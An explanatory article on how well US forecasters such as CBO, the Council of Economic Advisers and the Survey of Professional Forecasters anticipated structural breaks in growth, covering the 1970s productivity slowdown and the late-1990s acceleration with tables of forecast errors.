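# How well macroeconomic forecasters have anticipated structural breaks in growth

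## What counts as a break in growth, and who tries to forecast one?

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services a country produces. Statisticians measure it as the rise in real gross domestic product (GDP), which excludes the effect of changing prices. In rich countries growth varies from year to year, but its average over ten or twenty years has often held steady, and governments plan budgets and pensions around that average. Occasionally the average moves to a new rate and stays there, which economists call a structural break. The United States has had at least three since the Second World War: a slowdown after 1973, an acceleration in the mid-1990s and another slowdown from about 2006.

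Faster growth raises income tax revenue and reduces spending on unemployment insurance, so a government that misses a break in growth can misjudge its debt for years. Some economists and AI developers also expect artificial intelligence to cause a new acceleration, possibly much larger than earlier ones. How well forecasters anticipated past breaks is some evidence of how much warning there would be.

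### The parts of growth

An economy can produce more because people work more hours or because each hour yields more. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when workers have more machines, buildings and software to work with, and it also rises when the same labour and capital simply yield more than before. That last part is total factor productivity (TFP), also called multifactor productivity. One line of growth accounting puts the pieces together:

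growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour + growth of TFP

Here α is the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital. Textbooks often set it at about one-third. If capital grows by 3% a year, hours by 1% and TFP by 1%, output grows by about 2.7% and labour productivity by about 1.7%.

Statisticians measure output, hours and capital, and calculate total factor productivity (TFP) growth as the output growth that hours and capital don't explain, which includes any measurement errors. Betz (2025), in *CBO's Economic Forecast*, lists some of the factors that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the US Congress's nonpartisan budget agency, expects to affect TFP, including public infrastructure, research spending, cheaper energy, auctions of radio spectrum, and the age and schooling of new immigrants.

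Trend growth is the growth rate that remains once temporary ups and downs are removed from the data. Potential output is the output an economy can sustain without rising inflation. Both have to be estimated, even in hindsight. Guisinger, Owyang and Shell (2018), in *Comparing Measures of Potential Output*, point out that there is no "truth" to check a measure of potential output against. They instead compared six measures by the interest-rate policy each would have implied. A forecast of potential output can therefore be checked only against later estimates, unlike a forecast of GDP, whose error can be measured.

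A break in trend growth can come from the labour force or from productivity. Labour-force trends are easier to foresee because most of the people who will be working in fifteen years are already alive, although immigration can make projections wrong. Forecasters have no comparable information about future productivity, and most of the breaks they failed to anticipate were in productivity.

### Levels and growth rates

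A fall in output need not change the growth rate for long. In an ordinary recession, output drops below its trend, then grows faster than usual until it returns to the old path. The US government shutdown of autumn 2025 was a small example of a dip followed by an almost full recovery. CBO estimated in an October 2025 letter, included in *Transparency at CBO* (CBO, 2026), that the shutdown would take 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points off annualised growth in the fourth quarter. It expected the economy, which produces roughly $30 trillion a year, to recover most of that output later and permanently lose between $7 billion and $14 billion.

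Sometimes the loss is large and output never returns to its old path, even if it then grows as fast as before. This is a permanent change in the level of output. After a break in the growth rate, by contrast, the gap between the old and new paths widens every year.

A change of one percentage point in annual growth is hard to notice within a year, but it makes a large difference to income over a generation. An income of 100 that grows by 2% a year reaches 122 after ten years and 181 after thirty. At 3% it reaches 134 and 243, which is 10% and 34% more than at 2%. At 1% it reaches only 110 and 135, which is 9% and 26% less.

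Over a decade, a one-off drop in output and a lasting slowdown in growth can look alike. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate (2017) observed in *The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output* that after the 2007–2009 recession, estimates of potential output fell by about as much as the persistent decline in output itself. They also noted that CBO's 2007 projection of US income in 2017 was about 13% above the actual figure. A one-off drop would produce that gap, and so would ten years of growth about 1.2 percentage points slower than projected. After another decade, the gap would still be 13% if the drop was one-off, but about 28% if the slower growth continued.

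### The forecasters

Several institutions publish growth forecasts on a regular schedule. These are the ones whose records come up most often:

| Forecaster | Who produces it | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | Staff of the nonpartisan agency | Current year and the next ten; usually twice a year |
| US Administration | Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), Treasury, Office of Management and Budget | The President's budget window, about ten years |
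| Blue Chip consensus | Average of more than 40 private-sector economists | Monthly for the near term; the long-run version spans seven years |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) | More than 30 private and academic forecasters, surveyed by the Philadelphia Federal Reserve | Quarterly for the next few years; once a year, average growth over ten years |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF) | IMF staff, for nearly all member countries | About five years; main editions twice a year |

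All of them forecast GDP growth, and most also forecast inflation and unemployment. Fewer explicitly forecast productivity, though CBO does, and the SPF collects forecasts of its ten-year average growth. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Forecasts and Projections*, the World Bank's forecasts cover the current year and the next two. A boom and a higher trend are nearly impossible to tell apart over so short a horizon.

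The forecasters also assume different things about policy. CBO has to assume that current tax and spending laws will generally stay in place. The Administration assumes that Congress will adopt the President's proposals, and each Blue Chip forecaster makes a private guess. Economists such as Chinn (2026), in *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast*, call the Administration's forecast the "Troika" forecast because three bodies produce it jointly. One of them is the CEA, the President's own panel of economists.

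Administrations of both parties have forecast faster growth than CBO. In spring 2022, the Council of Economic Advisers projected average growth of 2.3% over the coming decade and CBO projected 2.0%, according to *Hubris in Scorekeeping*, a newsletter essay. That difference compounds to about 3% of output. The gap is far wider in 2026, with CBO projecting 1.8% a year through 2036 and the Administration 3.0%, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*. This gap is about as large as a historical break in growth, though some of it comes from the different policies the two forecasts assume.

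Academic economists have no such schedule. Some answer the SPF, and others sit on CBO's advisory panel, whose agenda for October 31 began with a session on forecasting TFP (CBO 2025). They mostly publish methods for estimating the trend or arguments about where technology is heading. Their record is harder to score than an agency's because they rarely attach a date and a number to a prediction.

### How CBO builds a projection

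CBO's method is a useful example because the agency documents it well and its weak point is typical. CBO produces the forecast mainly for use in its budget projections. Arnold (2018) explains in *How CBO Produces Its 10-Year Economic Forecast* that the agency uses projected wages, for example, to forecast income tax.

As Betz describes it, CBO starts with potential output. It projects the potential labour force, then the flow of services from the capital stock (the buildings, equipment and software in use), then potential TFP in the nonfarm business sector. It combines these in a growth model of the type Robert Solow introduced in the 1950s, in which technical progress is determined outside the model. CBO then uses a separate model of the whole economy to project how actual output moves around potential.

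CBO includes the business cycle in only roughly the first five years of its projections, according to an explanation it gave when they ran to 2025. The later years therefore reflect almost entirely its view of the trend, and any break it expects should appear there. In CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), potential output grows by 2.1% a year to 2030 and by 1.8% from 2031 to 2036. The slowdown comes from potential labour force productivity, which is output per potential worker and so differs slightly from output per hour.

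TFP is the crucial number, and Betz says CBO bases its long-run rate on a weighted average of TFP growth over the past 25 years. Staff then add the effects of policies or economic changes that depart significantly from that history. AEI reports that CBO's current productivity forecast includes a boost of 0.1 percentage point from artificial intelligence.

An average over 25 years moves slowly by design. If every year counted equally, a one-percentage-point jump in TFP growth that had already lasted five years would raise the average by only 0.2 points. Giving recent years more weight would speed this up but would also cause more false alarms. No average of past growth can move before growth does, so staff can anticipate a break only by adjusting the average using their own judgement.

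Critics have attacked this reliance on the past. Arnold calls projecting TFP particularly challenging because TFP is by definition unexplained growth. The Cato Institute's *Could CBO Be Underestimating GDP Growth* quotes that passage and calls extrapolating historical trends "just lazy". It cites 1983–89 and 1996–2000, when growth was 4.4% a year and CBO had forecast less. But only the second period coincided with a change in the productivity trend. The 1980s expansion began as a rebound from a deep recession, and CBO identifies no shift in productivity in that decade. Extrapolation is a reasonable way to forecast unexplained growth as long as the trend holds. The criticism is stronger when the trend breaks, but a critic still needs to show that another method would have done better without predicting breaks that never came.

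### Anticipation, recognition and dating

Saying that forecasters "saw" a break can mean three different things. Anticipation means forecasting the new growth rate before the change happens. Recognition means noticing the change while it is under way, and is naturally measured by the delay in years. Dating means identifying in hindsight when the break occurred.

Dating a break afterward is much easier than recognizing it as it happens or anticipating it, and hindsight makes both of those look easier than they were. CBO now places the three American shifts in 1974, 1997 and 2006, but with data through 2022. A forecaster in 1975 had about a year of bad figures, which a recession could explain. Any assessment of how well forecasters anticipate breaks must also count false alarms against them, since someone who predicts a break every year will eventually be right.

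A fair test of anticipation or recognition needs the real-time data available when forecasters were working, rather than today's series, because statistical agencies revise GDP for years as better source data come in. When CBO finished its forecast in January 2009, official figures showed real GDP falling at an annual rate of 0.5% in the third quarter of 2008. CBO (2023) reports in *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* that the revised figure is a fall of 2.1%.

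Over a long sample, it matters less whether forecasts are compared with early or revised data. The typical error of CBO's two-year growth forecasts is 1.3 percentage points on the latest data and 1.2 on the data available just after each forecast period ended. Revisions matter most around turning points, which is when forecasters especially need accurate data.

### How large the errors are, and where they come from

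CBO evaluates its own forecasts every couple of years. The latest edition, CBO (2025), *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record: 2025 Update*, covers forecasts from as early as 1976 and compares them with those of the Administration, the Blue Chip consensus and the SPF. The 2023 edition gives the following errors for real output growth, in percentage points. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, averaged over two or five years, so a positive figure means the forecast was too high. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight.

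| | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year forecasts (1980–2021), average error | about 0 | 0.3 | about 0 |
| Two-year forecasts, root mean square error | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Five-year forecasts (1979–2018), average error | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Five-year forecasts, root mean square error | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

CBO uses such errors to put a range around its forecasts. Its five-year root mean square error, on a slightly longer sample, is 1.2 percentage points, so around a central forecast of 1.9% it gave a two-thirds chance that growth over the next five years would average between 0.6% and 3.1%. The breaks in labour productivity growth since 1973 were mostly shifts of about one and a half points, which would have moved GDP growth by somewhat less. A break of the usual size could therefore leave GDP growth inside CBO's range, or only just outside it.

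Five-year forecasts of growth are more accurate than two-year ones. CBO (2017) explained that longer forecasts depend more on underlying trends than on short-term cyclical movements, which are very hard to predict. Over five years, a recession and its recovery partly cancel out. The longer forecasts have this advantage only if the underlying trend does not change.

Forecasters can have an average error near zero and still miss changes in the trend. Both CBO and the Federal Reserve tended to forecast too little growth in the 1980s and 1990s and have tended to forecast too much since 2000, so the errors offset each other in the average. Forecasters who adjust slowly to a changing trend would be expected to make long runs of errors in one direction, though recessions and weak recoveries also contributed to these runs.

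When CBO made large overestimates, the Administration and the Blue Chip consensus of private forecasters usually did too. Comparing these forecasters can therefore show which is slightly more accurate in general, but it is little help in judging whether a break was foreseeable, because they shared most of their data and the assumption that the past average would continue.

CBO's 2023 list of the main sources of error has seven entries:

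- turning points in the business cycle
- changes in labour productivity trends
- changes in crude oil prices
- the long decline in interest rates
- the fall in labour's share of GDP
- data revisions
- the coronavirus pandemic

The 2017 edition singled out the first three. Most of the others mainly concern inflation, interest rates, wages or short swings in output. Changes in productivity trends are the entry that corresponds to a break in growth. CBO attributes these changes to capital accumulation, education and technological innovation, which are all hard to forecast and, in its words, "only easily identified several years after the fact".

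## Did forecasters foresee the slowdown after 1973?

American labour productivity grew by about 3% a year from the late 1940s to the mid-1960s and by about 1.5% a year in the 1970s. Official forecasters did not predict the fall, and US government economists needed about five years to estimate it realistically. An oil shock, a deep recession and high inflation came at the same time and could plausibly explain a few bad years.

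### What the Council of Economic Advisers expected

The fullest record of official opinion comes from the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which estimated trend productivity growth in seven of the eleven years from 1970 to 1980. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects these estimates from the annual *Economic Report of the President*.

| Published early in | CEA estimate of trend growth | Latest year of data |
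|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.8% | 1969 |
| 1971 | 2.8% | 1970 |
| 1974 | 2.4% | 1973 |
| 1977 | 2.1% | 1976 |
| 1978 | 2.1% | 1977 |
| 1979 | 1.5% | 1978 |
| 1980 | 1.5% | 1979 |

The CEA's figures cover the whole economy, while most later estimates leave out government and farms, so changes are easier to compare than levels. The CEA cut its estimate by 1.3 percentage points over the decade, and the trend that Edge and colleagues fitted to data up to 2003 fell by about 1.5 percentage points.

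The CEA first cut its growth estimate in early 1974, before productivity collapsed. It had data only through 1973, so it was probably responding to the slower growth of the late 1960s. Its next two reports, which covered the worst of the recession, gave no estimate. By 1977 it had made just over half of its eventual cut, and by 1979 all of it. A simple rule that adjusts the estimate each year by a fixed fraction of the gap between actual and estimated growth matches the later estimates reasonably well.

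Even in 1979 the CEA treated part of the slump as temporary. According to official figures at the time, which Nordhaus tabulated in 1980, output per hour in private nonfarm business grew 2.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but only 0.5% a year from 1973 to 1979. The CEA's figure of 1.5% was much higher than the official 0.5%, but later revisions have raised the official figure towards it.

The CEA then became too optimistic again. In each year from 1983 to 1991, it forecast that productivity growth in nonfarm business would recover to between 1.8% and 2.1% a year. The figures available at the time showed no such recovery. The economist Alan Blinder, whom Edge and colleagues cite, calculated in 1997 that growth had averaged 1.1% a year over the previous 23 years.

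Other forecasters were slower to accept the change. CBO wrote in 2002 that forecasters in the middle and late 1970s kept assuming that the productivity trend of the previous two decades would continue. Its own five-year forecasts from the late 1970s overestimated real growth by about 3 percentage points a year, an error of roughly 15% of output by the fifth year. A 1.5-point slowdown in productivity growth could account for only about half of that error. The recessions of the early 1980s, which fell inside those five-year periods, explain part of the rest.

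### Nordhaus's warning in 1972

The economist William Nordhaus published a much lower forecast in 1972, a year before the oil shock. *The Recent Productivity Slowdown* reported that growth in output per hour had already fallen from 3.1% a year in 1948–55 to 2.5% in 1955–65 and 1.9% in 1965–71.

He split the economy into twelve industries to see whether productivity growth had slowed within them or whether the mix of industries had changed. After correcting for the business cycle, he found a slowdown of about 1.2 points between the first and last periods, of which the changing mix accounted for 0.9. Much of the mix effect came from farming. In the early postwar years an hour of farm work produced less than half the national average, so each worker who left for an average job elsewhere raised productivity. But farming's share of hours worked had fallen from 18% in 1948 to 5% in 1971, so few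 workers were left to move. Meanwhile, services and government, where measured productivity was also low, were taking a growing share of workers.

Nordhaus then assumed that each industry would keep its own postwar trend and projected the mix of industries forward. This implied productivity growth of 2.1% a year to 1980.

In 1971, George Perry of the Brookings Institution had forecast productivity growth of 2.86%. He blamed the weak late 1960s partly on the large numbers of women and young people entering work, who earned less and, he assumed, produced less per hour. He expected productivity growth to recover as the labour force stabilised. Nordhaus tested this explanation industry by industry and could neither confirm nor reject it. Edward Denison argued in testimony to Congress in 1972 that there had been no slowdown. All three had essentially the same data, but Nordhaus and Perry disagreed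 about whether the previous five or six years were the exception or the new norm.

Nordhaus came closest, but his forecast of 2.1% was still too high. He expected the slow growth of 1965–71 to continue and did not foresee a second, larger fall. His method could hardly have predicted one, because it held the trend within each industry constant. Part of his explanation rested on poor data. About a third of the decline in gains from workers changing industries came from finance, insurance and real estate, where, as Nordhaus himself pointed out, the official statistics count the rental value of owner-occupied homes as output but record no labour for it.

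Nordhaus's forecast for total output looks much better. He expected potential output to grow by about 3.4% a year, against an official estimate of 4.3%, and the CEA's later revision put its growth at 3.5% a year from 1970 to 1976. But he had expected employment to grow by only 1.6% a year, and Perry later estimated that potential employment grew by 2.3% a year in 1970–76. Productivity grew more slowly than Nordhaus expected and far more people looked for work, so his two errors largely cancelled. This made the change in productivity hard to see from total output alone.

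### A bad recession or a new trend?

In 1974 output per hour in American business fell by about 3.5%, the first sizeable fall since the war. Productivity often falls early in a recession because firms keep workers they expect to need again, and it recovers when sales do.

Perry (1977), in *Potential Output and Productivity*, attributed most of the weakness to the recession. He excluded 1974 as a special case, arguing that employers had misjudged the downturn and kept adding staff long after output fell. Without that year, an equation with an unchanged productivity trend overpredicted productivity in 1976 by only 0.6% to 1.1%, depending on how he specified it. He called the period "unusual, but not unusually unusual", having found errors of comparable size in seven of the twenty years before 1974.

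Perry's results depended heavily on which years he used. When he estimated one version of his equation on data only up to 1973 and projected it forward, productivity in 1976 was 3.1% below the projection. He discounted this result because he thought isolating the latest years biased the test towards finding a permanent slowdown. That is a reasonable worry, but fitting the old trend to the new data has the opposite bias, because the bad years pull the trend down and so look normal against it. Perry also tried a modest slowdown starting in 1969 and couldn't decide whether to include it in the model. He published both versions, with potential output growing at 3.9% or 4.05% a year. The CEA projected 3.5%, and the forecasting firm Data Resources about 3.35%.

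Perry gave little weight to oil, citing a calculation by his colleague Arthur Okun that substituting labour for expensive energy could not have cut output by more than 0.2%. Later evidence counts against this part of his argument. Three decades on, Nordhaus's *Retrospective on the 1970s Productivity Slowdown* found that the slowdown was concentrated in the most energy-intensive industries, which had also suffered large falls in output. NBER's summary of that work, *The Productivity Slowdown of the 1970s* (2005), lists pipelines, car repair, and oil and gas extraction as the worst affected. Okun had estimated only the output lost through substitution, which would miss much of the damage in shrinking industries. Still, productivity growth stayed low for almost a decade after oil prices collapsed in 1986, so energy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

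Several economists who discussed Perry's paper in 1977 thought he was too optimistic. Otto Eckstein, of Data Resources, pointed out that the capital stock's growth had slowed from 3.9% to 2.9% a year, which by standard growth accounting would take a third of a percentage point off potential growth. Franco Modigliani replied that this was mere assertion, since nobody had established how closely productivity depended on capital. Perry had tried several measures of capital in his equations and found no significant effect.

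Peter Clark, whose work lay behind the CEA's revised estimates, objected more directly. He found the fall in productivity in 1974 easy to understand, but he doubted that the shortfall was only temporary because it had lasted through the recovery of 1975 and 1976. In his equation, growth slowed from about 2.7% to 1.9% a year after 1966, and the level of productivity then dropped by 2% to 3% from 1974. He saw the 1974 drop as a one-off loss and had not identified a new fall in the growth rate. The CEA's unofficial projection for 1981 was more optimistic and assumed that the economy would make up the loss, but even the pessimists of 1977 turned out to be too optimistic.

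After two more years of poor figures, most economists accepted that growth had slowed. In 1978, Clark published a detailed study of the slowdown and its causes, with an emphasis on weak capital formation. In *Issues in the Analysis of Capital Formation and Productivity Growth* (1979), Clark put growth at nearly 3% a year up to the mid-1960s, about 2% in 1965–73 and 1% or less in 1973–78, and wrote that there could be "no doubt" of a dramatic slowdown. Denison, who had been sceptical in 1972, published *Accounting for Slower Economic Growth* in 1979.

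By 1979, economists had recognised the slowdown but disagreed about its causes. Norsworthy, Harper and Kunze (1979) cited separate groups of studies on energy, the make-up of the labour force and shifts between industries. Kopcke (1980) attributed much of the slowdown to slower capital accumulation. Without agreement on the causes, economists had little basis for predicting when the slowdown would end.

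### How the mistake fed inflation

An economist who overestimates potential output will also overestimate how much spare capacity the economy has. Low interest rates or extra government spending then look safe even though they are likely to push up prices. Athanasios Orphanides argued in 2003 that the Federal Reserve made this mistake in the 1970s. According to Wegmüller (2016), in *International Evidence on Time-Variation in Trend Labor Productivity Growth*, Orphanides attributed part of the decade's high inflation to the Fed's failure to measure the productivity slowdown in real time.

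The CEA's own revisions, which Perry reprinted, suggest how large the problem was. On the CEA's old series, output in 1973 was 2.4% below potential, so there seemed to be room for expansion. The series it published in 1977 put 1973 output about 0.5% above potential. For 1976, the revision reduced the estimated shortfall from 11% to 7%.

Slower productivity growth was only one of three reasons for these changes, and all three worked in the same direction. The CEA had also raised the unemployment rate it considered consistent with potential output, from 4% to 4.9% in 1976, and government statisticians had recalculated past growth using newer prices, which lowered it by about 0.2 points a year.

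Some economists saw the danger. Perry's more cautious estimate implied that output would have to grow by 5.7% a year from 1976 for unemployment to fall to 5% in 1981, a pace he acknowledged had no postwar precedent. Michael Wachter, commenting on the paper, warned that a growth policy based on Perry's figures carried "major inflationary risks". Orphanides's argument can only partly explain the inflation, because inflation had been rising since the mid-1960s and a mistake about productivity after 1973 can't have started it.

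### Did growth really break in 1973?

Economists still disagree about when the slowdown began, and some formal tests do not detect a break in the United States at all. These tests measure how unlikely the data would be if average growth had never changed. Edge and colleagues tested for a single break at any date. For nonfarm business, evidence as strong as theirs would appear about 10% of the time without a break, so it is suggestive at best. When they included farms, the figure was about 1%.

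Wegmüller tested fifteen rich countries for breaks in productivity growth, using data from 1960 to 2013 for most of them. He found breaks in Canada, Finland, France, Italy and Japan, all between early 1973 and late 1974, but no significant break in the United States. Most of the slowdowns in those five countries were much larger than the American one. Japanese productivity growth fell from 8.2% a year to 2.5%, and Italian growth from 6.4% to 1.5%. The American shift was only about as large as the ordinary year-to-year variation in productivity growth, so a test could easily miss it.

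Results for the United States also depend on the data. Wegmüller cites John Fernald, who used data on private business productivity through 2004 and dated a break to the second quarter of 1973. But he also cites Luca Benati, who found a break in only one of twelve American productivity series, the one for manufacturing.

A gradual slowdown would explain some of this confusion, because tests for sudden breaks are poor at detecting slow drift. Wegmüller therefore tried a second method that lets the trend change a little each quarter, and found weak evidence of a gradual decline in American growth followed by a partial recovery. Clark's figures, which show growth falling from 3% to 2% and then to 1%, also fit a slowdown in stages.

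*The US Productivity Slowdown*, an NBER working paper subtitled "A Case of Statistical Myopia", denied that productivity growth changed in 1973. After adjusting for changes in workforce quality and other biases, its author found equal productivity growth in 1965–73 and 1973–78. That comparison included only five years of data after the supposed break. Nordhaus concluded in his retrospective that the slowdown of the 1970s had survived thirty years of scrutiny and data revisions.

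McCririck and Rees (2016), in *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth*, fitted a model of the whole economy to data on output, consumption, investment, wages, inflation and interest rates. They found one break, most likely in the early 1970s, which cut TFP growth from about 0.6% to 0.3% a quarter. Their model also implies that households and firms did not adjust their expectations until the early to mid-2000s. This is hard to reconcile with the CEA's 1.5% figure in 1979, although ordinary households may well have been slower to adjust than professional economists. McCririck and Rees inferred these expectations from economic behaviour rather than from surveys, so the thirty-year delay is much less certain than the CEA's published figures.

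How well forecasters did depends on when the slowdown began. If the break came in 1973, Nordhaus came closest to anticipating it, and the CEA took about five years to recognise its size. If the slowdown began in the mid-1960s, Nordhaus was describing one already under way, and the CEA took well over a decade to recognise its size.

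## Did forecasters foresee the acceleration of the late 1990s?

American productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, after two decades at about 1.4% a year. From the end of 1995 to the end of 2000, output per hour in nonfarm business grew by 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters did not expect this, and most barely changed their estimates of the trend until 2000. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued much earlier that technology was raising productivity growth, but he first suggested it three years too soon.

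### The long-run forecasts

Edge and colleagues collected the forecasts of long-run productivity growth that CBO, the CEA and the SPF published at the start of each year.

| Published early in | CBO | CEA | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1996 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
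| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2002 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 2003 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 2004 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% |

In early 1997, a year into the acceleration, none of the three forecasts was higher than it had been in 1995. CBO raised its forecast first and had made about half of its eventual increase by early 1999. The CEA and the SPF had raised theirs by only 0.1 points by then, and both added another 0.7 points in the following year. The forecasters had some excuse, because the official figures showed no acceleration until statisticians revised them. Still, the full adjustment took about five years, as it had in the 1970s.

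### Four years of surprises in GDP

Forecasts for the year ahead had larger errors. Krane (2003), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared GDP growth forecasts from CBO, the Administration, the Blue Chip consensus, the SPF and the Federal Reserve's policymakers. The table gives the average of the five forecasts at the start of each year, the official estimate published soon after the year ended, and the revised estimate from 2002.

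| Year | Average forecast | Early estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2.1% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 1997 | 2.1% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| 1998 | 2.2% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| 1999 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 2000 | 3.1% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| 2001 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

On the revised figures, growth averaged 4.4% a year from 1996 to 1999, about twice what forecasters expected. Faster productivity growth accounts for roughly half the gap. Much of the rest came from rising employment, as unemployment fell to 4% by 2000.

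All five forecasters predicted too little growth in all four years. Between 1980 and 1995, none had made four errors in a row in the same direction. Krane calculated that such a run of large errors would be extremely unlikely if each year's error were independent of the last, but errors that follow a missed break are not independent.

Forecasters responded to strong data, but they mainly revised their forecasts for the months the data covered. In the first half of 1998, growth beat the Blue Chip forecast by 1.5 percentage points, yet the Blue Chip economists raised their forecast for the second half by only 0.3 points. They treated each surprise as temporary and expected growth to return to a long-run rate of 2% to 2.5%. They also expected the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and Russia's default in 1998 to slow the economy. Krane found that forecasters had reacted to news in much the same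 way since the early 1980s, so he attributed the errors to the economy's unusual behaviour.

Unemployment was low but inflation stayed subdued, which suggested that the economy had not reached its limits. Forecasters had also underestimated every major part of private domestic spending, so no single industry could explain the economy's strength. Such evidence eventually led them to raise their long-run GDP growth forecasts, which reached around 3% or more by early 2001. The economy was then entering a recession, which they also did not predict.

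### What the miss did to the budget

CBO described the years from 1995 to 2000 as a mirror image of the late 1970s. Its two-year forecasts from 1996 to 1999 all underestimated real growth, by about 2 percentage points a year. Tax revenue far exceeded its projections.

Underestimating growth explains only part of CBO's revenue error. Taxes depend on incomes in current dollars, and in the first three of those forecasts CBO had also expected too much inflation, which offset some of its error on real growth. But even with a perfect GDP forecast it would have underestimated revenue, because wages and corporate profits, which the government taxes most heavily, grew faster than output. The share of compensation that employers paid as untaxed benefits, such as health insurance, had risen throughout the postwar period but fell from 1994. Measured total income also grew faster than measured total output,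 although in principle the two should be equal.

### Why economists doubted the "new economy"

Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Firms had bought computers for years while productivity growth stayed low, a puzzle economists came to call Solow's paradox.

The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation around 1990 by comparing the computer with the electric dynamo. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but at first many factory owners used a large electric motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The large gains came mostly in the 1920s, when owners gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the factory around the work. By analogy, computers would raise productivity once firms had reorganised to use them.

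David's comparison gave economists a reason to expect an acceleration, but no date. A forty-year delay after the first microprocessor appeared in 1971 would have put the acceleration around 2010.

By 1996 the idea of a faster-growing "new economy" was popular in business and politics. In February, President Clinton said nobody knew for sure that the economy could not grow faster than it had since 1970, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Settling for Slow Growth Is Seen Selling Economy Short* (1996). But his economic advisers kept their forecast for productivity growth at 1.2% or 1.3% until 2000.

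Many academic economists rejected the idea of a new paradigm. Paul Krugman wrote in *How Fast Can the U.S. Economy Grow?* that it "simply does not make sense". He explained in his column, *The Dismal Science*, that unemployment cannot fall forever, so employment can't outgrow the labour force for long, and that measured productivity was growing by only about 1% a year.

Believers in the new economy replied that the statistics missed much of the improvement. That may have been true, but it did not support their case for faster measured growth, because uncounted output is missing from both GDP and measured productivity. Krugman's arithmetic was correct, but he wrongly assumed that productivity would keep growing at about 1%.

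Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, defended the conventional estimate of 2% to 2.5% trend GDP growth in The American Prospect's *The Speed Limit* (1997). He distinguished two claims that critics often confused. One was that the economy could grow quickly for a while because high interest rates were leaving workers and factories idle. The other was that trend growth was, or could be, faster than the conventional estimate. He put trend productivity growth at 1.1%, its average since the 1970s slowdown. Barry Bluestone and Bennett Harrison replied in a letter to the magazine that they saw "many signs of a higher potential growth rate". They were closer to the truth for the next few years.

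Robert Gordon, a productivity specialist at Northwestern University, raised his estimate of trend productivity growth as the data came in, from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003, though part of the increase in 2000 came from changes in how statisticians measured output. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, traced the arguments behind these estimates. In 1998 Gordon wrote that productivity had failed to accelerate significantly. In 2000 he accepted that it had revived, but argued that the improvement came from computer manufacturing and the business cycle. By 2003 he considered that position refuted, though defensible given the data he had at the time. He also saw a second acceleration after 2000, but the boom faded around 2004.

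### Greenspan and the Federal Reserve staff

Greenspan is the best candidate for someone who foresaw the acceleration. His views can be dated because the Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meetings, where interest rates are set, after five years. Anderson and Kliesen (2010) followed the discussion meeting by meeting in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)*.

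In December 1992 Greenspan told the committee that computers might at last be raising productivity, because software had caught up with the machines. He admitted that the improvement might instead be an ordinary recovery from recession. By March 1993 he was more confident and suspected that the improvement was "basically real". Productivity growth then slumped, averaging less than 1% a year from 1993 to 1995 on the figures available in 2004. Others had also claimed that productivity growth accelerated in the early 1990s, but when Andrew Filardo tested that claim in 1995, his more reliable tests found no significant evidence for it.

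The staff had warned against this mistake. In August 1992 David Stockton, a senior Federal Reserve economist, reminded the committee that many people thought they saw a higher trend after the recession of the early 1980s and were disappointed. The committee had heard similar stories in 1984, when Frank Morris, president of the Boston Federal Reserve, reported that firms expected "extraordinarily high productivity" from new equipment. The staff kept their estimate at 1.25%, and productivity grew by 1.4% a year over the decade.

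Greenspan returned to the subject in December 1995, this time close to when economists now date the break. According to the transcripts in Anderson and Kliesen (2011), *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?*, he used David's research to argue that firms needed a long time to reorganise around a new technology. He thought changes on this scale came perhaps once in fifty or a hundred years. He called this view a hypothesis and expected to wait five to ten years for confirmation.

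He had several kinds of evidence:

- Business contacts told him that new equipment and software were changing how they worked.
- Orders for high-tech equipment had risen since 1993, even though the economy was sluggish.
- Wages and profit margins were rising while prices barely moved, which is hard to explain unless each hour of work yields more.
- Official figures implied that productivity in many service businesses had fallen for twenty years, which he found unbelievable.

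The argument from wages and profits was the strongest of these, because it did not depend on anecdotes. In 1998, for example, hourly pay in nonfinancial corporations rose by 4.0% but labour cost per unit of output rose by only 0.2%, so output per hour must have risen by about 3.8%.

Greenspan's point about service businesses was weaker evidence of an acceleration than it seemed. In 1996 he asked two staff economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to examine the official data. They found that measured productivity in unincorporated service businesses had fallen by about half a percent a year for two decades, which few people thought plausible. Greenspan later described their study as his key evidence against colleagues who wanted to raise interest rates. But if statisticians had underestimated productivity growth for twenty years, then it had been higher all along and had not necessarily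 risen recently. Corrado and Slifman concluded that the data did not support an acceleration.

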